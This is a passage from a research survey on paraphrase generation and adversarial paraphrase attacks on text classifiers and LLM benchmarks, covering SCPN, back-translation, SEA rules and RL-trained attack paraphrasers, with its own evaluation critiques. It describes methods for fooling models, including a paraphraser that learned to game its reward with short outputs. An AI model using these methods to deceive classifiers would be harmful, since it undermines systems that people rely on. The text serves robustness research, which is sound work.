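By the same calculation, about 92% of the machine translations had no grammatical errors. Bad grammar was a major source of failures with phrase tables, but here the main problem is meaning. Even in the lowest range, where almost no pairs were paraphrases, 94 of the 100 translations were grammatical. Wieting and Gimpel found that many of these pairs came from mistakes in CzEng, which had matched English sentences with the wrong Czech ones, so the network had fluently translated a different sentence. A grammar check would not remove such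 pairs, but filtering by paraphrase score removes most of them.

### Adding a target structure

Wieting and Gimpel trained an ordinary encoder-decoder model on their corpus and found that it tended to standardize its input. It turned "overall, i that it's a decent buy, and am happy that i own it" into "it's a good buy, and i'm happy to own it". This corrected the grammar, but the user could not choose how the sentence changed. Iyyer and colleagues gave the user that choice with their syntactically controlled paraphrase network, or SCPN.

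To learn to follow a requested structure, a network needs examples labelled with the structure of the output. Labelling millions of pairs by hand would be impractical, so Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser over both sentences of each ParaNMT-50M pair. During training, the network receives the first sentence and the parse of the second, and learns to write the second sentence. It therefore learns to express the content of one sentence in the structure of another.

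*Paraphrase generation* (Iyyer, 2020), a set of lecture slides on the method, gives an example of a training pair. The network receives "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" along with the parse of "are you sure that's not a topic for you to discuss with your priest?" and has to produce the second question. Both questions correspond to the Czech sentence "není to více téma pro tvého kněze?" Iyyer and colleagues trained the network on every pair in both directions. Otherwise it would have learned only to turn original English into machine translation, and would have picked up the translation system's patterns.

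The labels contain parser errors. In the slides, the parse of the question "isn't that more a topic for your priest?" has the structure of a statement without a subject. Film subtitles are probably harder to parse than edited prose because they contain fragments and informal questions.

A parse is a tree, but the network needs a sequence, so Iyyer and colleagues wrote each tree as a string of brackets and labels without the words. "She drove home." becomes

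(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Inside the phrases are a pronoun (PRP), a past-tense verb (VBD) and a noun (NN). For a long sentence, this string can contain hundreds of symbols, too many to write out for every paraphrase. Users can therefore specify a template, which is only the top two levels of the tree. The template for "She drove home." is S → NP VP, followed by the full stop. "The old man next door sold his boat." has the same template, so a template fixes the broad arrangement of a sentence but not its length or detail.

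### Inside the network

SCPN first splits the input sentence s1 into words and parts of words, so that it can process rare words in pieces. It then encodes s1 with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time while updating a vector that summarizes what it has read. This LSTM is bidirectional, meaning that it reads s1 both from left to right and from right to left. A second LSTM, which reads in one direction only, encodes the target parse p2.

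The decoder has two LSTM layers and writes the paraphrase one piece at a time. At step t it computes a new state

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

where the semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end:

- w_{t−1} represents the previous word. In training this is the word in the actual s2, and in use it is the word that the decoder has just written.
- a_t is an attention-weighted average of the encoded input sentence, and carries the content.
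- z_t is an attention-weighted average of the encoded target parse, and carries the structure.

An ordinary translation decoder has only the first two. To calculate the attention weights, SCPN scores a pair of vectors u and v as uᵀWv, where W is a matrix learned in training. An encoded item with a higher score gets a larger weight in the average.

The model recalculates its attention weights at every step, so the decoder can draw on different parts of the parse as it writes the sentence. Iyyer and colleagues use this method instead of compressing the whole parse into a single vector, because a string of several hundred symbols contains too much information for one vector.

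The network also has a copy mechanism. When choosing the next word, it combines probabilities for the words in its vocabulary with probabilities for the words in the input sentence. This makes it easier to carry over names and other unusual words unchanged. It also helps the paraphrase keep most of the original words, which makes it easier to tell whether the change in structure affected the classifier.

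### From a template to a paraphrase

The network just described needs a full parse, while the user supplies only a template. In early experiments, Iyyer and colleagues gave SCPN the template alone. The output often lost the original meaning and tended to be short and formulaic. The network seemed to need the full parse to determine the paraphrase's length and clause order.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues solved this with a separate network, the parse generator. It takes the target template and the input sentence's parse, and produces a full parse that fits the template. It has the same architecture as SCPN but works on parses instead of sentences. Their released code contains the two networks as separate files because they trained them separately.

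One of the SICK sentences in Iyyer's slides, "The man is standing in the water at the base of a waterfall", shows how the parts work together.

1. A parser analyses the sentence. At the top level, it is a noun phrase ("The man") followed by a verb phrase (everything else).
2. The user chooses the template S → NP , PP , VP. This calls for a noun phrase, then a prepositional phrase between commas, then a verb phrase.
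3. The parse generator fills in the lower levels. The opening noun phrase, for instance, becomes a determiner and a noun.
4. SCPN encodes the original sentence and the new parse. It writes "The man", and the parse then calls for a comma and a preposition. The original has two prepositional phrases that could go there, one about the water and one about the waterfall.
5. The finished paraphrase is "The man, at the base of the waterfall, is standing in the water".

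The paraphrase changes "a waterfall" to "the waterfall" and otherwise only rearranges the sentence. A phrase table could not have produced that rearrangement by replacing one short phrase.

### Choosing templates and filtering the output

Not every template suits every sentence. A long sentence with several clauses, for example, will not fit into a noun phrase. Iyyer's slides show SCPN's outputs for "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" with four templates.

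| Requested structure | Output |
|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| Quoted words, noun phrase, verb phrase | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes", you said. |
| Question beginning with a modal verb | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
| Noun phrase, preposition, two noun phrases, verb phrase | look at the time the thief comes. |

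The first is a reasonable paraphrase, although it turns "seem to be" into a prediction. The second adds a speaker, and the last two mean something else altogether. All four are grammatical, so where the template didn't suit the sentence, the network changed the meaning rather than producing bad English.

Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M for every sentence, rather than picking suitable ones for each, and then filtered the results. To pass, a paraphrase needed a similarity to the original of at least 0.7 and an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5, meaning that the two shared many short word sequences. They chose both thresholds after checking how different settings affected the output.

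The similarity score came from a model that Wieting and Gimpel had trained on their corpus. The model represents a sentence by two averages, one of its word vectors and one of the vectors for its three-character sequences, and compares sentences by cosine similarity. Word order has almost no effect on these averages. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would score close to 1, so a paraphrase that swapped the two animals would pass the filter. The filter is better at catching paraphrases that change the subject or drop much of the content. ParaNMT-50M was graded with a slightly different score, from an earlier model, so the audit does not show what share of pairs above 0.7 on this score are good.

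The software toolkit OpenAttack includes a later implementation of SCPN that does not filter paraphrases by their overlap with the original or their similarity to it. The code parses the sentence, generates a full parse for each template and writes the paraphrases. Its ten default templates include a bare noun phrase and a sentence fragment. Its output probably contains more sentences like the one about the thief, and its results are not directly comparable with those of Iyyer and colleagues.

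### How often the output has the requested structure

Iyyer and colleagues measured how often SCPN produced the requested syntax by parsing its output and counting a match only if the top two levels of the parse tree were identical to the requested template. Each input sentence came from a ParaNMT-50M pair set aside for evaluation, and the other sentence in the pair supplied the target structure.

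| What the network received | Output with the requested template |
|---|---|
| The full parse of the other sentence | 64.5% |
| A full parse generated from the template | 51.6% |

In use, SCPN is given only the template, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The parse generator almost always follows the template, with 99.9% of its parses matching. But its parses can differ from the real ones at lower levels, with phrases missing or in a different order, and Iyyer and colleagues suspect that this confuses the decoder. They also note that the measure is strict, since many of the paraphrases that fail differ from the template by a single phrase.

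In another respect, the measure is lenient, because each target template came from an existing paraphrase of the sentence, so the content could usually fit it. In an attack, SCPN applies the same twenty templates to every sentence, and many will fit badly. The measure also does not account for meaning, so a paraphrase can match its template perfectly and be about something else.

Syntactic control is still not easy with newer language models. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write sentences that fit a given parse tree. Given a tree that would fit "There is always a chance", it wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has one adjective too many. They got better results from smaller models with a method that extends many partial sentences in parallel, estimates how well each fits the tree, and replaces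 poor candidates with copies of better ones. This raised GPT2-large's score from 12.31 to 93.69, where 100 means the trees match perfectly. However, the models could write about anything, whereas a paraphraser must also keep the meaning of a particular sentence.

Iyyer and colleagues compared SCPN with NMT-BT, which paraphrases by neural back-translation through Czech and takes no template. NMT-BT's paraphrases had the same template as the input 28.7% of the time and matched the template of the other sentence in the pair only 11.1% of the time. By this measure, SCPN's 51.6% match rate reflects control over syntax beyond the variety that back-translation produces anyway.

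NMT-BT mostly changes individual words. In one film review from Iyyer's slides, "far more pleasurable" became "much more enjoyable", and the clauses stayed in the same order. In another, an actor's "frailty" became "weakness" and "ruthlessness" became "recklessness", which has a different meaning. If a classifier's prediction changes on paraphrases like these, the new vocabulary is the likely cause. SCPN also replaces words, as it did when "burglar" became "thief", so a changed prediction on one of its paraphrases may not be due to the new structure.

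## How is a paraphrase that fools a classifier found, and how often does it succeed?

SCPN and NMT-BT generate paraphrases without any information about the classifier under attack. The simplest attack is therefore to generate several paraphrases of a sentence and check whether any of them changes the classifier's prediction. Iyyer and colleagues did this with ten paraphrases per sentence from each system. For SCPN, they drew ten templates at random from the twenty most frequent. For NMT-BT, they took the ten most probable results of beam search, which builds several translations in parallel and keeps the most probable partial ones at each step.

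The classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs, a simple design that worked well for many tasks in 2018. Pretrained models such as BERT have since replaced it, so the results below describe classifiers of that time. On the original test sets, the LSTMs correctly labeled 83.1% of examples in SST, with two possible labels, and 82.1% in SICK.

Iyyer and colleagues counted a held-out example as broken if the classifier labeled the original correctly but mislabeled at least one paraphrase. Human judges gave about a fifth to a third of the supposed adversarial examples a different label from the original's.

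| Paraphraser | SST examples broken | SICK examples broken |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 41.8% | 33.8% |
| NMT-BT | 20.2% | 20.4% |

These figures are shares of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong, which cannot count as broken. If the classifier labeled close to 83.1% of the held-out SST sentences correctly, SCPN broke about half of those correctly labeled sentences.

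Rewording only the first sentence of each SICK pair may have made that attack easier, because the two sentences then share fewer words. A classifier that relies on shared words might change its answer.

### What "at least one of ten" measures

A broken rate of 41.8% can occur even if a much smaller share of the paraphrases fool the classifier. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the prediction, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

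In practice the chances are not independent, because paraphrases of the same sentence resemble each other. With ten paraphrases per example and a broken rate of 41.8%, the share of all paraphrases that changed a correct prediction could be anywhere from 4.2%, if exactly one succeeded for each broken example, to 41.8%, if all ten did. The broken rate suits an attacker, who can choose the wording, but a developer who wants to know how often an ordinary rewording causes an error needs the average over all paraphrases.

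Writing more paraphrases also makes it more likely that an attacker will mistake one that changes the meaning for a success.

SCPN probably beats NMT-BT partly because its paraphrases are more varied. The ten most probable translations of a sentence often differ by only a word or two, so they give the attacker fewer distinct chances than ten different templates do. Iyyer and colleagues tried a beam search that favours varied outputs, but crowd workers judged that 49% of the results were not paraphrases. Even so, NMT-BT broke a fifth of the examples in both datasets, mostly by replacing words, which Iyyer's team called alarming.

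### Scoring each paraphrase

Ribeiro and colleagues scored each paraphrase by how close it was in meaning to the original sentence, so that a program could try the closest ones first and stop when the rest were too different. They called a paraphrase that fooled the classifier within this limit a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. They generated the paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back, using the method of Mallinson and colleagues.

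The same translation model gives a probability P(x'|x) for each paraphrase x' of a sentence x. The score divides this by P(x|x), the probability that the round trip returns the original sentence unchanged:

S(x, x') = min(1, P(x'|x) / P(x|x))

The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original.

The division is necessary because the probabilities of everything the model could write for a given sentence add up to 1, so when a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets a low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one review sentence has a dozen good paraphrases. The best has a probability of 0.02, and the original has 0.04. Another sentence has only one good paraphrase, with a probability of 0.2, and the original has 0.4. The second paraphrase is ten times as probable as the first, but dividing each probability by that of the original sentence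 gives both a score of 0.5.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language classifiers, justifies the ratio differently, on the grounds that longer sentences are inherently less probable. This is also true, since a sentence's probability is a product with one factor per word, and dividing by P(x|x) largely corrects for length. But two sentences of the same length would still need the correction that Ribeiro and colleagues describe.

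To set the lowest acceptable score, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether sample paraphrases were equivalent to their originals. They then chose 0.0008, the threshold that best separated the accepted paraphrases from the rejected ones. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. This is less lax than it sounds, because the differences in probability for each word multiply. If a paraphrase replaces three words and each replacement is a tenth as probable as the original word, the score is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, just above the threshold.

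In their survey, Madsen and colleagues give the threshold as 0.8, a thousand times higher than in the original paper. At that value, a single replacement half as probable as the original word would disqualify a paraphrase. Anyone who programmed the method from the survey would therefore find far fewer adversaries than the original paper reports.

An example from the original paper shows how the ranking works. When asked "What color is the tray?", a model that answers questions about pictures gave the correct answer, "pink". In order of score, the four paraphrases that changed its answer to "green" were "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?" The first two are equivalent to the original and the third is close enough to be useful, but the last is ungrammatical.

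To measure how often the search succeeds on sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues also took 100 review sentences that the classifier got right and compared the best-scoring SEA for each with rewordings by three crowd workers. Each worker had ten attempts, saw immediately whether each one changed the prediction, and then picked the closest successful rewording. At least ten other workers rated how similar each result was in meaning to the original, and a result counted only if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

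The program succeeded in 26% of the 300 comparisons and the workers in 25%. When workers chose from the program's five best candidates instead of writing their own, the rate rose to 33%. These figures are lower than SCPN's broken rate partly because they exclude results that the raters rejected.

The program and the workers often succeeded on different sentences. The program made small changes, such as turning "Today the graphics are crap" into "Today, graphics are bullshit". Its sentiment paraphrases differed from the originals by an average of 9 characters, compared with 43 for the workers, who often rearranged the whole sentence.

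### From single paraphrases to rules

A developer fixing a classifier may not have time to read hundreds of separate adversaries, so Ribeiro and colleagues looked for replacement rules that change many predictions, such as "replace *movie* with *film*". They called these semantically equivalent adversarial rules, or SEARs.

Their algorithm has three stages. It first proposes rules from the SEAs it has already found, comparing each SEA with its original to find the shortest run of words that accounts for the change. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the simplest rule replaces "What" with "Which". The algorithm also proposes rules that include neighbouring words, such as "What color" to "Which color", and rules that match any word of a given part of speech instead of a particular word, such as "What" plus any noun.

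The next stage removes unreliable rules. The program applies each rule to the sentences that contain its target and keeps the rule only if at least 90% of the results are equivalent to their originals. The rule that changes "What" to "Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", while the version that requires a noun after "What" avoids this error. The program measures equivalence with the score S, so a bad rule can pass if the score is wrong, and a person therefore reviews the final list.

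The last stage selects a short list of rules that together change as many predictions as possible. For a set of rules R, the program adds up the following over all sentences x:

Σ_x max_{r in R} S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))

Here r(x) is the sentence x after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if r(x) is equivalent to x and changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum for each sentence, a second rule that changes the prediction for the same sentence adds nothing unless it has a higher score.

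Finding the best set of rules would take too long, so the program builds one greedily, adding at each step the rule that increases the total score most. In an invented example, rule A breaks sentences 1, 2 and 3 with a score of 0.6 each, rule B breaks sentences 1 and 2 with 0.7 each, and rule C breaks only sentence 4 with 0.5. The program picks rule A first because its total is 1.8. Rule B would then raise the scores for sentences 1 and 2 by only 0.1 each, adding 0.2 to the total, so the program picks rule C next, which adds 0.5.

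The total is submodular, meaning that a rule adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. When such a total never decreases as rules are added, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the algorithm to fastText, a classifier that averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in a text. They trained it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested it on sentences from IMDB reviews. The last column of the table below gives the share of correct predictions that became wrong.

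| Rule | Sentence before the change | Prediction before and after | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| is → was | Ray Charles is legendary. | positive, negative | 4% |
| movie → film | Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked. | negative, positive | 2% |
| film → movie | Excellent film. | positive, negative | 1% |
| this → that | Now this is a movie I really dislike. | negative, positive | 1% |
| determiner + noun + is → it is | The movie is terrible. | negative, positive | 1% |

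None of these changes should affect the sentiment, though some alter the meaning. Replacing "is" with "was" changes the tense, and "it is terrible" no longer identifies what is terrible.

FastText averages the vectors for a sentence's words and word pairs, which helps explain how a word like "film" could matter so much in a short sentence. "Excellent film" contains two words and one word pair, so replacing "film" changes two of the three vectors. A larger classifier that reads words in context might not have this weakness.

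The rates of 1% to 4% are not comparable with the broken rates for SCPN, because a rule makes one fixed change and usually applies to only some sentences, whereas SCPN had up to ten tries at every sentence. A set of rules can also change more predictions than a single rule. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules each, and then to review the program's rules. The experts' own rules changed an average of 3.3% of the correct sentiment predictions, while the program's rules that they accepted, also limited to ten, changed 10.9%.

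### Replacing words from a phrase table

Finding replacements takes less work with a phrase table such as PPDB, which already lists millions of them. In *AdvEntuRe*, Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) used PPDB to make new entailment examples. They took 24,273 pairs of single words from S, its smallest and most reliable size. When one word of a pair appeared in a sentence with the right part of speech, they replaced it with the other and labelled the new sentence as entailed by the original.

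One replacement turned "a dirt bike rider" into "a dirt motorcycle rider". The meaning is still fairly clear, but people don't usually say "dirt motorcycle". Replacements from WordNet can be worse. In one, a rider who "catches some air" off a hill instead catches "some atmosphere".

Kang and colleagues then combined the new sentences with the original pairs. If sentence A entails B, and B entails its reworded version B', then A must entail B'. When they reworded A as A' instead, they left the label undefined if A entailed B, because A' may not entail B even if A entails A'. For example, "A man is playing soccer" (A) entails both "A man is playing a game" (A') and "Someone is playing soccer" (B), but A' doesn't entail B because the game may not be soccer.

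To keep an entailment label when A is reworded, the new sentence must entail A, so that it also entails everything A does. The same holds for a contradiction label. A neutral label instead requires A to entail the new sentence, because added information might settle a question that A left open. An attack that rewords A and assumes every label stays the same, as SCPN's does, therefore needs paraphrases that are equivalent to A.

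Kang and colleagues made their examples to train a classifier, not to attack a fixed one, so they measured accuracy instead of a broken rate. Adding the PPDB examples to 5% of SNLI's training data raised test accuracy from 69.18% to 72.81%. A tester could turn the method into an attack by applying the replacements to held-out pairs and keeping the altered pairs that changed the prediction.

The PPDB pairs, together with word lists from WordNet and SICK, could be applied to the training sentences in 17,258,314 ways. Kang and colleagues sampled from these at random. They also trained neural generators to write new second sentences, and adjusted the generators to produce examples on which the classifier did badly. Later attacks made much more use of feedback from the classifier.

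### Searches guided by the classifier's output

Most classifiers give a probability for each label, which an attacker can use to tell whether a paraphrase is close to fooling the classifier. If rewording one sentence of a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.70, the prediction hasn't changed, but the attacker has reason to keep that rewording and try another sentence.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, built an attack on whole documents around this idea. It rewords sentences first and then individual words:

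1. A paraphrase model trained on ParaNMT-50M writes up to 15 alternatives for each sentence. The program removes those whose word vectors are too far from the original's.
2. The program tries the alternatives and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the wrong label. It repeats this until that probability reaches 0.7 or it has reworded the maximum share of sentences, which was 20% for reviews and news and 60% for emails.
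3. If the wrong label is still below 0.7, the program turns to single words. It uses the classifier's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's vector, to pick the five most influential words. It then tests combinations of replacements for them, and repeats the step until it succeeds or has replaced 20% of the words.

Only an attacker who can see inside the classifier can use the gradient. Lei and colleagues did not use it for whole sentences, because rewording a sentence can change the number of words, and the gradient then no longer lines up with the right positions.

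In one example, an LSTM classifier labelled a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer as positive with complete confidence. The program replaced a sentence saying that the pricing was cheaper than "some of the big name conglomerates out there" with one saying that the price was cheaper than "some of the big names below". The classifier then labelled the review as negative, again with complete confidence.

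Lei's team tested the attack on news articles labelled real or fake, emails labelled spam or not, and Yelp reviews with one or five stars. The classifiers were an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short runs of words. The table shows their accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | CNN before | CNN after | LSTM before | LSTM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.1% | 35.4% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
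| Emails | 99.1% | 48.6% | 99.7% | 31.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.6% | 23.1% | 96.4% | 30.0% |

For Yelp reviews, the attack changed about 75% of the CNN's correct predictions and 69% of the LSTM's. In five of the six cases, it was more effective than an earlier attack that could replace half of the words in a document but could not reword sentences. The exception was the LSTM on Yelp reviews.

Sentence paraphrases accounted for much of the success. When Lei and colleagues let the program replace only 10% of the words in a review, it fooled the LSTM about 5% of the time. When the program could first reword up to 60% of the sentences, the rate rose to almost 60%. A document gives an attacker many more opportunities than a single sentence from SST or SICK, so these rates should be higher than for short texts.

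Lei and colleagues also proved that, for certain simplified networks, a greedy search of this kind achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result, the same guarantee that applies to the selection of SEARs. These networks include one whose internal state is a single number, but not the LSTM they attacked, whose state has 512 numbers. The evidence that the search works well on the LSTM is experimental.

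### Training the paraphraser to attack

A guided search starts over with every document. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) instead trained the paraphraser itself to produce wording that fools a particular classifier. They started with a version of T5, a large pretrained encoder-decoder model, that could already paraphrase, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards.

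Write c(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of the original sentence x, and c(x') for the probability it gives to the same label on the paraphrase. The reward is

r = max(0, min(α, η × δ × (c(x) − c(x'))))

The number η scales the reward and α caps it. The term δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes all the automatic checks and 0 if it fails any. If a paraphrase passes and lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is η × 0.6, capped at α. If the paraphrase raises the probability or fails a check, the reward is zero.

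To pass the checks, a paraphrase must have less than a 0.2 probability of contradicting the original according to an entailment model, be similar in meaning according to another model, and probably be acceptable English. Roth and colleagues added two more checks after the model learned to earn rewards by producing very short outputs, or by adding a word such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end, which could soften a sentence enough to change the prediction.

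Before updating the model, they subtracted two quantities from the reward. One was the average reward for paraphrases of the same sentence, so that the model would not be rewarded merely because a sentence was easy to attack. The other was a penalty that grew as the model's outputs became less like those of the original paraphraser, since without it the model might stop writing coherent English.

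In testing, the model generated 48 paraphrases of each sentence. An attack succeeded if at least one paraphrase passed the checks and changed the classifier's prediction. The table gives success rates on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and financial news sentences for several ways of choosing the 48 paraphrases. For the trained model, the table shows the better of two training settings.

| How the 48 outputs were chosen | Reviews, before training | Reviews, after | Financial news, before training | Financial news, after |
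|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, some added variety | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, more added variety | 24.5% | 66.0% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Ordinary beam search did worst before training, when variety helped, but best after training, because the model's most probable outputs then tended to fool the classifier. On average, 19.6 of the attack's 48 paraphrases of a review succeeded.

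The best success rates are 61.9% for reviews and 82.0% for financial news in the paper's text, but 85.5% and 88.1% in its table. A later comparison in the paper uses the higher numbers. Results varied a lot between training runs, and Roth and colleagues reported whichever of three runs did best on separate validation data. Success meant passing automatic checks, but in a small human evaluation on financial news, only 59% of the trained model's adversarial examples kept the original label.

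Roth and colleagues compared their model with attacks that replace words one at a time. On reviews, the trained paraphraser succeeded 85.5% of the time with 48 classifier runs per sentence. A word-replacement attack that averaged 52 runs succeeded 67.7% of the time, and the most successful one reached 93.9% but needed 976 runs. The 48 runs do not include those during training, when the classifier scored every paraphrase to determine its reward, so the method saves runs only for someone who plans to attack many sentences.

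The approach also worked against BERT, a pretrained model of a newer type than the LSTMs and fastText. BERT had to classify questions by the kind of answer required, such as a place or a person. The paraphraser succeeded on 42.2% of questions before training and 95.8% afterwards. One of the published successes changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", which arguably asks for directions instead of a place, so a different label may have been correct.

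The more recent *RL-ATTACK* (2026) also rewards a drop in the classifier's confidence. Its standard reward is the size of the drop, but it also considers multiplying the drop by the classifier's original confidence. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 both earn 0.3 under the standard reward, but they earn 0.27 and 0.18 under the second, which gives more weight in training to texts about which the classifier was confident. The altered text has the same number of tokens (words or parts of words) as the original, so the method is closer to word replacement than to free paraphrasing.

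*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar approach to the questions used to test large language models. A generator produces several paraphrases of each question, and the attacker runs them on a target model and a group of reference models. The attacker keeps the paraphrases that make the target fail but don't change the reference models' performance. These can be used directly as attacks or as training examples to improve the generator.

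The attacker uses reference models to find paraphrases that lower one model's score without affecting the others. This may also filter out paraphrases that change the correct answer, because the reference models would probably change their answers too, and the attacker would then discard those paraphrases. A search that uses only the classifier under attack can't filter them out this way.

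## How often do the sentences stop being paraphrases or become ungrammatical?

Iyyer and colleagues had crowd workers check the output of SCPN and NMT-BT in two studies. The workers rated paraphrase quality in the first study, and in the second they labelled adversarial examples without being told the original label. In each study, roughly a fifth of the judgments were unfavourable to the paraphrase, but for different reasons. The studies' design makes the exact rates uncertain.

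### Rating the paraphrases

In the quality study, workers compared a sentence with its paraphrase and gave the paraphrase one of three ratings:

- 0 if it was not a paraphrase of the original
- 1 if it was a paraphrase but ungrammatical
- 2 if it was a grammatical paraphrase

Some outputs are hard to rate on this scale. One SCPN paraphrase of "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" ends in "the borg will be prepared for everything for everything", which is probably a 1. Another, "the borg here will be prepared for everything", is grammatical but leaves out Picard's help, so one worker might give it a 2 and another a 0.

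The sentences came from the part of ParaNMT-50M that Iyyer and colleagues had set aside for evaluation. Three workers rated each of 100 pairs.

| System | Not a paraphrase (0) | Ungrammatical paraphrase (1) | Grammatical paraphrase (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with templates | 18.3% | 19.3% | 62.3% |
| SCPN with full parses | 22.3% | 14.0% | 63.7% |
| NMT-BT | 17.7% | 17.3% | 65.0% |

The row for templates matters most because the attacks used that version of SCPN. Almost 38% of its ratings were below 2. The best phrase replacements from 2005 failed about as often, though they changed only a few words.

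The percentages in the table seem to be shares of 300 individual ratings, not majority verdicts on 100 pairs, because each one matches a whole number of ratings out of 300 (18.3%, for example, is 55 ratings). The 95% margin of error on 18.3% would be about 4.4 percentage points either way if the three workers' ratings were independent. It would be about 7.6 points if the workers always agreed, because 300 ratings would then contain no more information than 100. In both cases the differences between the three systems are too small to show that one is better, and Iyyer and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

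When NMT-BT used a more varied beam search, workers rejected 49% of its outputs, which also counts as a 0 on this scale. So plain back-translation scored better partly because it stayed close to the most probable wording.

All the rates in the table are for paraphrases that passed the filters for word overlap and similarity. Anyone who uses a version of SCPN without these filters will probably see higher rates.

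Iyyer and colleagues also rated only pairs in which the paraphrase had a different template from the original. This made the comparison fairer to SCPN, which is meant to change the structure. But more than a quarter of NMT-BT's paraphrases keep the original template, and these are probably among the least likely to fail. Its failure rate over all its output may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

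The scale also undercounts bad grammar, because a sentence rated 0 gets no grammar rating. For SCPN with templates, at least 19.3% of the output was ungrammatical, and the share would be almost 38% if every sentence rated 0 was also ungrammatical. Raters accepted the sentence as a paraphrase in 245 ratings, and in 58 of those (24%) they judged it ungrammatical.

### Whether the paraphrase introduced the error

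Morris and colleagues object that Iyyer and colleagues did not clearly ask whether the change had introduced errors. They make the same criticism of a well-known study of word replacement.

Some of the originals in ParaNMT-50M are ungrammatical. One is "damian encouraged me, criticized, he he always made me go a little deeper." SCPN turned it into "but damian supported me, he always made me go a little deeper." A strict worker could call the paraphrase ungrammatical because a comma joins two complete sentences, but the original has the same fault and also repeats a word, so the paraphrase is more grammatical. The paraphrase's main fault is that it leaves out the criticism.

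Morris and colleagues propose showing judges both sentences and asking whether the changes introduced grammatical errors. Workers in the SCPN study saw both sentences but were not asked whether the errors were new, so the 19.3% includes an unknown number of errors that were already in the original sentences.

The ratings of NMT-BT suggest that this number could be substantial. Two experts who audited ParaNMT-50M found grammatical errors in about 8% of the machine translations. NMT-BT uses the same Czech-to-English model, yet crowd workers called at least 17.3% of its paraphrases ungrammatical. Part of the gap is because NMT-BT first translates the English into Czech, which adds mistakes. Inherited errors and stricter judges could explain the rest.

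### The same scale applied to other paraphrasers

Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, used the same three-point scale to evaluate SynPG, a network that performs the same task as SCPN but trains without paraphrase pairs. During training, SynPG receives a sentence's unordered words and its parse, and learns to rebuild the sentence. To paraphrase a sentence, it receives that sentence's words and a different parse.

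Huang and Chang compared SynPG with back-translation through German and with SIVAE, an earlier network that also takes a parse as input. For each system, three workers rated 100 filtered paraphrases of sentences from ParaNMT-50M.

| System | Not a paraphrase (0) | Ungrammatical paraphrase (1) | Grammatical paraphrase (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German back-translation | 14.0% | 22.4% | 63.6% |
| SIVAE | 22.0% | 20.3% | 57.6% |
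| SynPG | 23.7% | 32.0% | 44.3% |

Only the German system paraphrases by translation. Of its outputs, 63.6% were grammatical paraphrases, almost the same as the 65.0% for NMT-BT. The two studies used different languages, translation models and workers, so the agreement is some evidence that about a third of neural back-translations of such sentences are not grammatical paraphrases.

SynPG did worse, mainly on grammar. Huang and Chang attribute this to its freedom to depart from the original structure. They did not have workers rate SCPN, and their filter required less word overlap than the SCPN study's filter (0.3 instead of 0.5), so the ratings do not show which model produces better paraphrases.

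Workers rated 20.3% of SIVAE's outputs ungrammatical and said another 22.0% were not paraphrases. These figures are odd because Huang and Chang report that most of the outputs were very similar to their source sentences, which they describe as usually grammatical. Some outputs were presumably bad, since SIVAE did not copy every sentence exactly. But if near-copies also received low ratings, part of the failure rate in all these studies comes from the source sentences and the raters. Having workers rate exact copies would have shown whether it does.

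An attack that depends on changing a sentence's structure needs paraphrases that are good and have the structure the attacker requested. Huang and Chang counted how often an output both matched the requested template and received a quality rating of 2. This happened for 28.9% of SynPG's outputs and 11.0% of those from German back-translation, which takes no template.

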